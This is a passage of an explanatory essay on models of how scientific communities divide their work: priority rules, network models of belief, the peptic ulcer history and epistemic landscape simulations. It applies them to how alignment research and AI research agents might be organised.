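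That split is best only if the methods never both succeed. If their successes are independent, the best split is 76 to 24, but Marge still leads to 68 to 32, because it rewards the long shot's workers even when the favourite also succeeds and their answer isn't needed. The priority rule removes some of this waste by giving the entire prize to whichever method finishes first. Suppose each worker receives what her presence adds to her method's expected winnings. The community then settles at 71 to 29 if each method is equally likely to finish first when both succeed, and at about 77 to 23 if the favourite always finishes first in that case. The best split lies between these two. Muldoon and Weisberg report that in Strevens's analysis, too, the priority rule draws more people to the likelier project than Marge does, which brings the community closer to the optimum.

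Strevens argues that the priority rule works well when any success after the first adds little for society. A second proof of a theorem usually adds little, but he notes in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) that a second cure for a disease may help some patients whom the first does not. Alignment methods may be more like cures, since a developer could use two imperfect methods together. If so, the rule would give too little credit for the second one.

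How the winning side divides the prize also matters. If everyone on the winning method is equally likely to be the discoverer, all 100 people in the worked example still work on the favourite under the priority rule, because the possibility of losing a race cannot make the long shot more attractive.

Races for priority can attract too many people as well as too few. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists deciding whether to leave their ordinary work and compete for a big discovery. In one example, three linguists race to decipher a Stone Age inscription. The prize is worth 20 units, each entrant gives up 4 to get started, and the racers together lose 5 from the ordinary work they neglect. Alice, the strongest, would be 11 units better off if she raced alone. But Bob, who is half as productive, has a one-in-three chance of beating her and can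 expect to gain 1 unit by entering. He enters, and their combined gain falls to 7, which is 4 less than Alice would have gained alone. Society gets the answer in two thirds of the time Alice would have needed, but Bob entered for a chance at her prize and would have done so even if the extra speed was worth less than 4 units to everyone else.

Paying people for what they add also has a practical drawback, because somebody must find out what each person added. Less information may be enough. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, shows that an unequal split of credit between the one who makes the breakthrough and the rest can lead collaborators on a risky project to put in the efficient amount of effort, even when they cannot observe each other's effort.

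### When nobody knows the curves

To use Kitcher's formula, a field needs both ceilings and k, which alignment researchers can't look up. Mistakes about the ceilings do little harm, because the formula depends on their logarithms. In the worked example, raising the estimate of the long shot's ceiling from 5% to 20% increases the number of workers assigned to it only from 25 to 39. If the methods never both succeed, the long shot deserves some work as long as its ceiling is above about 0.4%.

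Mistakes about k do more harm. If k is 0.02 instead of 0.05, it takes 35 workers to halve the gap between a method's chance of success and its ceiling, and the best split is 95 to 5. If k is below about 0.018, everybody should work on the favourite. A community that chose 68 to 32 when k was really 0.02 would have a 49.3% chance of an answer, compared with 51.9% if everyone worked on the favourite. So people who disagree about how many researchers a 10% agenda should have may be disagreeing about how soon the leading agenda will run out of useful work for newcomers. Economists have not measured this either. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates which distribution of guaranteed funding would maximise researchers' output, but does not model how they choose projects.

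Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that anyone could know the curves even in principle. They argue that a research programme rests on either sound or faulty assumptions, so its true chance of success is one or zero. For example, chemists who worked on phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, were never going to find the principles of chemical reactions that way. A figure such as 10% can therefore only be someone's credence, and scientists' credences will differ. This seems too strict, since Kitcher defines the chances relative to what the community currently knows. But their practical point still holds, because people with the same evidence about a new method can read it differently.

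To find out how much this matters, they simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one under Marge. The scientists sat at random points on a surface 35 units across, and each could see only what colleagues within a certain distance were doing. When everyone could see everyone, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results. When they could see only 12 units away, most worked on the easier project, and below 7 units none worked on the harder one.

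The worked example shows why. Under Marge, a worker on the favourite who knows about all 99 of her colleagues there will move to the long shot. If she knows about only 35 and assumes there are no others, she will think the favourite still needs her, and stay.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists see where everyone worked but gave them different beliefs about how easy the projects were, with the average belief correct. Between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12% did when one project was much easier than the other. Most of them went to the easier project, although in a community of 50 most went to the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the priority rule to worsen crowding on the easier project, perhaps leaving nobody on the one less likely to succeed. In these runs, not knowing where other people worked did far more damage than disagreeing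 about the projects. That is encouraging for a small field, because counting people is easier than agreeing on a project's odds of success, and Arb Research's survey of alignment agendas already includes rough headcounts.

Software developers faced the same ignorance when organising AI research agents. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand agents working under a few hundred lead agents. The developers had the lead agents propose projects and compete for grants of computing time, because a central planner would have to know in advance which questions will produce useful results, and that knowledge is scattered and largely missing. They have not yet compared this system with a central planner given the same resources.

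Cheap AI labour would also change the best split. If the example had 1,000 workers instead of 100, the best split would be 518 to 482, because both methods would be so close to their ceilings that the difference between them would hardly matter. But the formula assumes that each worker makes a fresh attempt. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates, so 1,000 agents may contribute much less than the 1,000 workers in the formula.

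### A fixed problem with a fixed prize

Kitcher's chemists agree on what they are looking for and can tell at once whether an answer is right. Romero (2017, *Novelty vs. Replicability*) objects that the case for the priority rule depends on findings holding up when others repeat them, and that the rule discourages checking. The objection is stronger in alignment, where researchers disagree about the goal and a method can look successful on today's models and fail on later ones. If the favourite might only appear to succeed, some of the people the model assigns to either method would do more good by testing the results.

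The chemists also learn nothing as they work. A split of 68 to 32 is best for people who must choose a method once and cannot switch. Real scientists reconsider as results arrive. The simulated scientists in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) also compare the rival theories every few rounds and can switch.

Finally, the winner in the model gets the same prize whether or not they judged the odds correctly. This matters only when people disagree about the odds, because those who join the long shot will then tend to be the ones who overrate it. Under equal credit in the worked example, a worker who correctly puts the long shot's ceiling at 10% stays on the favourite, while one who wrongly puts it at 13% moves to the long shot because she expects a better chance of the prize there. Her mistake raises the community's chance of an answer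 by almost half a percentage point. Kitcher had people like her in mind when he wrote that a ruler in charge of science would want some scientists to be less clear-headed about the evidence.

A field that relies on such mistakes can't control how many optimists it has, and they will give it inflated estimates. It could instead pay people with accurate credences to do the same work. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that reaching a good division of labour depends on institutions as well as on scientists' separate choices. A funder, for example, can change the prize for success with the long shot. In the worked example, a prize 25% larger than the favourite's would be enough to attract the first clear-headed worker to the long shot. Keeping 32 there would take a prize about 3.4 times as large as the favourite's.

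## Stomach ulcers and the danger of agreeing too soon

A research community that starts out working on two methods can end up abandoning one, because researchers read each other's results and change their minds. Philosophers often illustrate this with peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the nineteenth century, some doctors blamed stomach acid and others blamed bacteria, which researchers had seen in ulcerated stomachs by 1875. Bacteria were the main cause, but for decades in the twentieth century almost nobody worked on the idea.

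People usually blame a single study, published in 1954 by the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer. He found no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach complaints. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) explains that Palmer had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Two researchers had warned about this in a 1940 paper that Palmer cited. Doctors went on treating ulcers by controlling acid. John Lykoudis, a doctor in Greece, gave his patients antibiotics from 1958 and reported great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him.

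Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw the bacteria again using a silver stain. His letter to *The Lancet*, *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (1983), describes curved and S-shaped bacteria in 135 biopsy specimens collected over three years. Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall then examined 100 consecutive patients. In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), they reported bacteria in 58 of them, including almost all those with ulcers.

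This did not prove that the bacteria caused the disease, since they might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged. According to The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel prize*, Marshall and Warren had no animal in which to test the idea, so in July 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria himself. He fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. One specialist called their theory "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard", but other researchers replicated the findings, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

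On this account, the doctors who gave up on the bacterial explanation after 1954 acted reasonably. They believed the largest study available, but as a group they spent about thirty years on the worse explanation. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models to show how sensible people can collectively make this mistake.

### How two bad results can end the search

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They know the old treatment well, so using it again teaches them nothing about which is better. Each researcher uses the new treatment only if her credence that it is better is above 50%. Their credences are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so researchers A and B use the old treatment while C and D test the new one.

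Suppose the new treatment really is better. A better treatment gives a good result 60% of the time and a worse one 40% of the time. The researchers revise their credences by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false):

**new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the treatment is better ÷ chance of it if worse)**

A bad result therefore multiplies everyone's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and a good one multiplies them by one and a half. In the first round, C and D both happen to get bad results. D began with odds of 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. Two bad results lower them to 0.86, a credence of 46%. The others' credences fall to 18%, 30% and 32%. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it, and they get no further evidence that could change their minds.

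The chance of two bad results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If C and D get one good and one bad result, the two cancel out and the group repeats the round. After two good results, A and B would switch to the new treatment too. Counting the repeated rounds, the group has a 31% chance of dropping the better treatment before all four have tried it.

Zollman points out that D would have carried on if she had not heard about C's result, because her own bad result would have lowered her credence only to 56%. Suppose the four researchers sit in a ring, with C and D on opposite sides, and each hears only from the two people next to her. After the same bad start, the next few rounds might go like this:

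| Round | Results | A | B | C | D | Who tests next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 33% | 49% | 51% | 66% | C and D |
| 1 | C bad, D bad | 18% | 30% | 41% | 56% | D |
| 2 | D good | 25% | 39% | 41% | 66% | D |
| 3 | D good | 33% | 49% | 41% | 74% | D |
| 4 | D good | 42% | 59% | 41% | 81% | B and D |
| 5 | B good, D good | 53% | 76% | 51% | 91% | All four |

D needed some luck, because another bad result in round 2 would have taken her to 46% and ended the search. After the first round, she had a one-in-three chance of never giving up if she saw only her own results, and no chance if everyone shared all their results.

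### Fewer contacts or firmer beliefs

Zollman simulated larger groups with a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. The old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the simulated researchers think the new one's rate might be 49.9%. Each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. The difference is so small that in about 46% of rounds the better treatment cures fewer than 500 of them, a result that counts as evidence against it.

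Zollman compared three arrangements: a ring, a ring with one member who also communicates with everyone, and a fully connected group, in which everyone hears from everyone. Over 10,000 runs of each, the plain ring found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was the fastest and the plain ring the slowest. He then tried every possible network of up to six people, and again the groups with fewer connections tended to be slower and more accurate. When only one person in a group of six was still testing the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most accurate network to abandon it in the next round.

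A second model, from 2010, offers another remedy. Its researchers start with beliefs of different strengths, as if each had already seen a certain number of patients. Suppose two researchers expect a treatment to succeed 60% of the time, and both know that the alternative succeeds half the time. One has a weak belief, equivalent to having seen three successes and two failures. The other's belief is equivalent to having seen 3,000 successes and 2,000 failures. Both then see 480 successes in the next 1,000 patients. The first researcher gives up on the treatment because her estimate drops to 48%, while the second carries on because hers drops only to 58%.

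If the result of 480 was bad luck, the second researcher has saved a good treatment. But if the treatment succeeds only 48% of the time, she will need to see 26 such batches before she abandons it. In a fully connected group of seven, with everyone testing the treatment, she would see that many in four rounds. In a ring, where she sees three batches a round, she would need nine rounds, or more if her neighbours had stopped testing it.

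That is why combining the two remedies does harm. When Zollman gave the researchers very firm beliefs, the fully connected group became the most accurate of the three. The sparser groups got worse, because more of them were still divided after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a range of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test them all and then gives way to agreement. Goldstone and colleagues (2023) similarly find that useful beliefs spread best with a moderate amount of exploration, so a feature that increases exploration is best paired with one that reduces it.

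### When less communication helps

Under Zollman's first remedy, scientists might sometimes do better by telling each other less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tests how much this depends on the numbers he chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with treatments that differed more, larger groups and different amounts of data, at least 10,000 times for each setting.

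The ring's advantage soon disappeared as the new treatment's success rate rose. When the rate was 51% instead of 50.1%, a ring of ten researchers found the treatment less than two percentage points more often than a fully connected group of ten. At 52.5% there was no difference. This is because a more effective treatment is less likely to look worse than the old one through bad luck. In a batch of 1,000 patients, that happens about a quarter of the time at a 51% success rate, but only about one time in twenty at 52.5%.

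Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication, because they collected much more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Limiting communication improved accuracy substantially only when the group was small, each round brought little data and the treatments were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and her co-authors find it odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They would prefer that researchers keep testing both options, or that a field follow a rule about how much data it needs before dropping one.

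Other modellers changed the assumptions as well as the numbers. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed how Zollman's model represents a theory's success, how scientists interact and how they choose what to work on. The effect of communication then varied strikingly with the conditions. In the model of Borg and colleagues, a scientist who meets an objection to her theory looks for a reply before she considers abandoning the theory. Groups that shared nothing did worst in this model, and groups that shared the most were often faster and no less successful.

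That last result does not directly contradict Zollman's. Borg and colleagues counted a run as a success if no rival theory ended up with more researchers than the best one, while Zollman required everyone to agree on the better treatment. They also ran each setting only 100 times. But the models' differing results are a good reason not to base policy on any of them. In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that nobody should yet take the results of such models as information about real science.

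The need for transient diversity has held up better than the advice about communication. Rosenstock and colleagues report that it holds in all the models they examined. It holds because researchers in these models learn about an option only by trying it, so a group that stops trying an option too early cannot discover its mistake.

### Whether Palmer's study was to blame

The ulcer case may not fit the models. Radomski and colleagues investigated whether anyone was still working on the bacterial explanation when Palmer published. They searched a medical database for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and could analyse 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in detail, while 145 mentioned acid.

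A wider search of the same database found 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from those years, of which ten also mentioned bacteria. For 1954 to 1964, it found 3,251, of which thirteen mentioned bacteria. Such papers were therefore about as rare before Palmer's study as after it, and most of the ten earlier ones were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers. This makes it unlikely that Palmer ended an active line of research, but the searches leave out work in other languages and cannot show whether he discouraged a revival that might otherwise have happened.

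Doctors had already turned away from the bacterial explanation for other reasons. Edward Rosenow had blamed streptococci for ulcers in the 1910s, but later researchers could not reproduce his results. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this worked well enough to remain a leading treatment into the 1970s. Ulcers also became common among soldiers in the Second World War, which drew attention to stress as a possible cause. Many researchers thought that several causes acted together, whereas the researchers in Zollman's models choose between two options.

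Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example of widely shared results misleading a whole field. When a mistaken study circulates widely, more people can spot the mistake, and controversy usually follows. Palmer's study caused none, even though the objection to his stain was already in print. This makes more sense if hardly anyone still cared about the bacterial explanation.

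The revised history still warns against neglecting an idea. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014 that the bacterial explanation deserved more work in the 1950s, because researchers had the means to answer each of the main objections to it. For example, they could have repeated Palmer's study with a silver stain. On this view, the field's mistake was to leave nobody working on those objections, whatever reason people had for abandoning the explanation.

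### Ways to keep an option open

Modellers have found several other features of a community that delay agreement. Mild confirmation bias, a tendency to discount evidence against one's own view, can help a group because its members stay with each option longer. Distrust between groups can have the same effect, and so can unfair treatment. If a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's findings, it learns more slowly and tries more options, and the marginalised group learns from everyone's results. Companies that keep their own findings secret while reading everyone else's gain in a similar way.

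A community shouldn't try to encourage most of these. Nobody can adjust the strength of people's biases, and strong bias or distrust can leave a field permanently divided. Researchers whose colleagues ignore them are wronged even if they learn more, and they may not get credit for what they find. Delay also does harm outside research. Tobacco companies paid for studies of asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease, and such campaigns are easier when a field is slow to agree.

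Restricting communication is hard and deprives people of useful results, but a temporary restriction can be worthwhile. When astronomers produced the first image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope, four teams worked on the data separately and compared their images only at the end. The similarity of their images was better evidence than it would have been if the teams had been correcting one another. But all four were trying to answer the same question, so their separation guarded against shared mistakes without preserving a rival theory.

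A community can also divide the work on purpose. Most researchers work on the option that looks best, a few test the others, and everyone shares the results. Nobody has to hold a biased belief or withhold anything. Funders are well placed to arrange this by reserving part of their money for less promising approaches, and they can choose by lottery among sound proposals when reviewers disagree about which are promising. Where changing direction requires expensive equipment or years of training, giving a few laboratories long grants makes more sense than expecting everyone to take turns. Those laboratories will probably make fewer discoveries, so it seems fair to compensate their members for the risk to their careers.

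This kind of planning may become more useful as researchers come to rely on the same AI tools. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated communities whose members could ask an AI system which methods to use. Giving everyone the same advice helped only if researchers relied on it moderately and could solve the AI's part of the problem mostly separately from the rest. Otherwise they settled too early on similar methods and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's situation worked better across a wider range of problems.

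### Stubborn belief and deliberate pursuit

In Zollman's original models, researchers always pursue the option they think is best, and the group stays diverse because they have different information. Zollman saw this as an advantage over Kitcher's approach, in which a reward leads some scientists to work on theories they believe are wrong. Borg and colleagues consider it a flaw that the models don't distinguish between believing an option is best and pursuing it.

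Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman relaxed the assumption in a model published in 2016. Each researcher usually takes the option with the better record but tries the other with a fixed probability. Sparse groups still did better when researchers rarely explored, but fully connected groups did better when they explored more, because somebody was always testing the option that looked worse and everyone could learn from the results. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both effects shrank when the options were easier to tell apart.

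In the example of the four researchers, two kinds of people could have kept testing the new treatment. If D had begun with a credence of 90%, she would still have been at 80% after the two bad results, and would have gone on testing because she thought the treatment was better. Or she could have begun at 66%, correctly updated to 46%, and gone on testing anyway because everyone else had stopped. Her next result would be equally informative in both cases, so the group needs somebody to run the trial but doesn't need her to believe in the treatment.

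A stubborn believer needs no special reward or plan to persist, since she thinks she is doing the obvious thing. But her colleagues may take her confidence as evidence, and a funder who asks her about the treatment's prospects will hear 80% when the results support a much lower figure. She will also be slow to stop. Starting from 80%, she would give up only after four more bad results with no good ones. Lykoudis probably kept treating patients with antibiotics out of conviction, and he happened to be right, but a doctor with the same conviction about a useless drug would have been just as hard to stop.

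A researcher who pursues an option she doesn't believe in can still give an honest estimate of its chances, but she needs a reason to make the sacrifice. Suppose the old treatment cures half of all patients, and the new one cures either 51% or 49%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the new treatment is better, she should expect it to cure 492 out of 1,000 patients, eight fewer than the old one. But if 100,000 people a year need treatment, discovering that the new one is better would mean 1,000 more cures every year. A 10% chance of that could justify many trials. However, she makes the sacrifice for each trial she runs, while everybody gets the information, so each researcher would rather somebody else did the testing.

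In medicine she would also face an ethical obstacle. Research ethics requires doctors to be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better before they enrol patients in a trial, a condition known as equipoise. A doctor who is 90% sure that the new treatment is worse has a duty to give patients the old one. Researchers whose experiments put nobody at risk have more freedom to work on ideas they doubt.

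A researcher who deliberately pursues an agenda she doubts also has no obvious point at which to stop. The stubborn believer works on whatever she thinks is best, so she will eventually stop if enough results go against her. The doubter has already decided to continue despite a low credence, so a slightly lower one gives her no clear signal to stop. She needs a stopping rule, which is a result or date, set in advance, at which she will end or review the work. In the example, D might decide to run ten more trials and give up if six or more go badly. She then has an 83% chance of keeping the new treatment if it is better and a 63% chance of dropping it if it is worse.

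## Simulated scientists searching for the best approach

The researchers in Kitcher's and Zollman's models choose between two known methods. Alignment researchers have many more options, most of them untried, because they can vary the question, the systems they experiment on and how they interpret the results.

To study this kind of search, Weisberg and Muldoon represented a research topic as a map in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). Each point is one approach, a combination of research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches lie close together, so two psychologists who differed only in the props they used to study children's pretend play would be neighbours. A point's height is the scientific significance of what a researcher would learn by taking that approach. The map is a grid of 10,201 points with two hills,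 and the rest is flat ground where the significance is zero.

The simulated scientists start at random points on the flat ground and can see only their immediate surroundings. "Controls" ignore everyone else and walk uphill when they can. "Followers" look at the eight points around them and prefer one somebody has already visited, if it is higher than where they are. "Mavericks" prefer points nobody has visited, and turn back when they are going downhill.

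Mavericks did far better than the others. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks 99% of the time, in 80 rounds on average. Groups of ten controls found both in 95 of 100 runs, but the median successful group needed 2,553 rounds. No group of ten followers found both. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the points with any significance, while 400 followers got stuck at 17%.

Weisberg and Muldoon then simulated mavericks and followers together. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of significant points visited from 7% to 15%, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17% to 28%. Because the gain was larger with more followers, they concluded that mavericks both make discoveries themselves and get followers moving. They also thought that being a maverick probably takes more resources, because a maverick can't borrow her colleagues' techniques and equipment,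 so they suggested that an ideal community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

Anyone who wants a field to keep a few people on unpopular agendas would welcome this result. But Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that groups made up entirely of mavericks outperformed every mixture in the model. Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation left out the disadvantages of being a maverick, so it did not show that followers were worth including.

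### A bug in the followers

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found that the followers had done badly because of a programming error in the original code. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited point only if it is higher than her own, but the program also moved her to points of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would step onto a new point, find that the only visited point nearby was the one she had just left, and step back. She repeated this for the rest of the run, so only followers who started beside a hill ever climbed one.

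The controls had a bug too, which made them stand still 98% of the time on flat ground. Scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then walked straight up it, found both peaks about 24 times faster. Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulation again:

| | Ten scientists find both peaks (original) | Ten scientists find both peaks (corrected) | Significant points visited by 100 scientists in 500 rounds (corrected) |
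|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 74% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 37% |

The scientists who ignored one another now did best. The mavericks also did worse than in the original, although the bugs were in the other two rules.

Alexander and colleagues also counted the followers' and mavericks' discoveries separately. A group of 100 followers visited 23% of the significant points on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries to the total but no longer helped the followers.

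Avoiding other people's work can still be useful, depending on how scientists do it. Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who steer away from their nearest colleagues but will cross ground that someone visited long ago. The median group of 100 such scientists found both peaks in 37 rounds, while the median group of 100 mavericks needed 54. The comparison is not quite fair, because the new scientists also had a small chance of guessing the direction of the summit once they reached a hill.

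Alexander and colleagues note that mavericks would also have a problem if results could be wrong, because they would avoid a good approach that somebody had mistakenly reported as worthless. In the ulcer case, a maverick would have learned that Palmer had already looked for bacteria and would have tried a different approach, when the field needed somebody to repeat Palmer's study with a better stain.

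How much scientists gain by learning from colleagues also depends on the shape of the map, and nobody knows which shape alignment research has. On a smooth hill, approaches similar to a good one tend to be good too, so learning from colleagues is worthwhile. Alexander and colleagues compared this with a more rugged kind of map, in which an approach is a list of yes-or-no decisions and the value of each decision depends on several others. Copying colleagues' successful changes made no difference to how good the scientists' approaches became when similar lists had unrelated values, but in one setting where similar lists had similar values, it cut the average search from 998 steps to 278. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) found that learning from colleagues and mixing strategies helped only when the problem was hard enough.

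### When explorers help everyone else

Thoma thought the original idea was sound but that Weisberg and Muldoon had modelled it badly. Her example is the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose 1936 book proposed a new approach but lacked formal models. Younger economists such as John Hicks supplied them. Hicks built on Keynes's work without repeating it, whereas the followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model spent much of their time on points that others had already visited, which earned them no credit.

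Thoma's "extractors" look for an untried approach close to the best one a colleague has found, while her "explorers" look for one as far as possible from anything their colleagues have tried. She also varied how far the scientists could see and move.

When the simulated scientists could see and move only one point at a time, mixing the two types did not help. After 50 rounds, a group of 40 explorers had found 15% of the total significance on the map, while a group split evenly between explorers and extractors had found 8%. But when the range was three points or more, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew as Thoma increased the range to ten. Explorers also made the outcome more predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of the share found was 12.5 percentage points for groups of only extractors, but 3.1 for groups in which 40% were explorers.

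This is probably because an explorer's discovery helps extractors only if they hear about it and can reach it. If the same is true of alignment research, a neglected agenda is worth more to the field when other researchers can understand its results and could retrain to use them. Scientists can also be too flexible. When Thoma let them move anywhere on the map, extractors abandoned the lower hill as soon as someone found the higher one, and overall progress slowed.

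Explorers in these groups would look unproductive if judged by their own results. At a range of ten points, the average extractor found more than four times as much as the average explorer, even though the group did better with explorers in it. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel work may persuade some scientists to explore. Her results held when she gave the map three or four hills, but they still depend on the map being smooth, an assumption that Alexander and colleagues questioned.

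The corrected models therefore support only a weaker version of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion. A few mavericks, who avoid the crowd, can make everyone else more productive if the others can find out what the mavericks discovered and follow them. The models don't support the claim that mavericks are the best searchers in general.

### Insurance against a bad strategy

Mixing strategies may also help a community that cannot tell which of them is bad. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated scientists trying to find which of 14 statistical models generated their data. At any time, one model is the consensus. In each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a rival model, collects new data and compares the two. The model that scores better becomes the consensus.

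The scientists differ in which models they propose. A "theory tester" adds or removes one factor from the consensus model. A "maverick" ignores the consensus and picks a model at random. A "boundary tester" keeps the consensus model but adds interactions between factors, to check whether a relationship holds under different conditions. Scientists in many fields use this last strategy, and it seems sensible.

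Devezer and colleagues compared populations in which 99% of the scientists used one strategy with a population divided equally among the three. They did this under two standard ways of scoring models, Akaike's criterion and Schwarz's criterion. The table gives the share of time for which the true model was the consensus:

| Population | Akaike's criterion | Schwarz's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory testers | 47% | 67% |
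| Mavericks | 41% | 72% |
| Boundary testers | 25% | 48% |
| Equal mix | 36% | 62% |

Boundary testers did badly because they kept proposing models that were too complicated. The mixed population did much better than they did, but worse than either of the other two populations. It did about as well as the average of the three single-strategy populations, which is 38% under Akaike's criterion and 62% under Schwarz's. On this measure, diversity protected against a bad outcome without raising the average, because a community that chose one strategy at random would do about equally well on average but have a one-in-three chance of ending up with boundary testing. The mixed population was also the quickest to reach the true model under Schwarz's criterion.

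Devezer and colleagues tested whether failed replications would alert a community that it had chosen badly, by adding scientists who repeated the previous experiment with new data. Populations dominated by boundary testers had almost perfect replication rates but spent little time on the true model, because they kept comparing one wrong model with another and the same wrong model kept winning. Devezer and colleagues warn against applying their percentages elsewhere, since the figures depend on features such as the number of possible models. But the mechanism is simple enough to occur in a real field. If everyone tests the same family of ideas, careful replication will not reveal that the right idea lies outside it.

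### Asking the same AI for advice

AI tools could push a whole community towards one family of ideas. An August 2026 simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, which used the rugged kind of map, found that identical AI advice often did harm. It had 100 research teams, each with an approach made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions represent choices like those a team makes when developing a drug, such as how to predict its chemical properties, which animal to test it on and how to involve patients. In the main runs, the value of each decision depended on nine others. The AI could advise on ten of the 20 decisions. Each team had the expertise to change only 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 by itself, depending on the setting.

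In each round of the main runs, a team had a 10% chance of looking at its contacts and copying the most successful one if that would be an improvement. Otherwise, it either asked the AI or tried changing one of the decisions it understood. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often teams asked the AI and ran each setting 1,000 times with and without it.

The simplest AI told everyone to copy the ten relevant decisions of the team currently doing best. This reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average, measured by how many decisions the teams disagreed on and for how long. The effect on the quality of the teams' final approaches depended on how far the AI's ten decisions could be settled separately from the other ten. When at least 80% of the dependencies were between decisions in the same group of ten, light or moderate use of the AI improved the final approaches. At 70% or less,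 light or moderate use helped little at best, and heavy use made them worse.

Teams lost out because they agreed on a good early answer before anyone had found a better one, and because they used up rounds asking for advice that did not suit the rest of their approach. For the most capable teams, which could change 15 decisions themselves, early gains from the AI often turned into losses by the end, while teams that could change only five kept a small gain.

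As a remedy, Fazelpour and colleagues tried an AI that copied a random team from the top tenth instead of always copying the leader. This kept the benefits of AI even under heavy use when the two halves were fully separate, but it did not help when they were interdependent, because the AI still did not account for each team's other decisions. A personalised AI, which found the single change that would most improve a particular team's approach, helped under a much wider range of conditions. When teams used it sparingly, they stayed at least as diverse as teams with no AI. The benefits grew when teams focused their own efforts on decisions the AI did not cover.

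Human communities can use a similar remedy without AI. In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, groups stayed diverse for longer when members copied a solution better than their own instead of always copying the best one, as long as they did not copy one another too often.

The case for personalised AI is weaker than it looks, because the simulated AI has perfect information about how well each change would work. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes suggested a random change, which did only slightly worse. But the teams could recognise bad advice immediately, so it lost them only one round. An alignment researcher may not learn for years that a suggestion was bad, and Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do far more harm in real science than in their model.

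### A population of AI researchers

In October 2026, Asaria and colleagues described a population of ten thousand AI agents that do research themselves. The developers used the landscape models to design the population. They assign lead agents to be mavericks, who propose risky work, followers, who extend work that is already producing results, or skeptics, who try to replicate or refute other agents' findings. The agents share results at periodic conferences, so that different approaches are tried before all the agents can see which is ahead.

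Three AI judges score each proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. In the first few rounds, the agents submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two. Asaria and colleagues do not yet know whether this judge is too harsh or the agents proposed few bold projects, even though some of them are mavericks.

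The grants protect agents who work on unlikely ideas better than most human institutions protect people. Agents receive computing time when their proposal is accepted, so a negative result doesn't reduce their funding, although it could affect their reputation. A skeptic can also win a grant to test a claim, whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

Asaria and colleagues began by asking the agents to improve the initial training of language models, without saying how. The agents' work converged on "growth", in which a developer builds a large model from a smaller, already trained one. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Several groups tested whether growth was still better when the computing used to train the smaller model was included, and they did not all agree.

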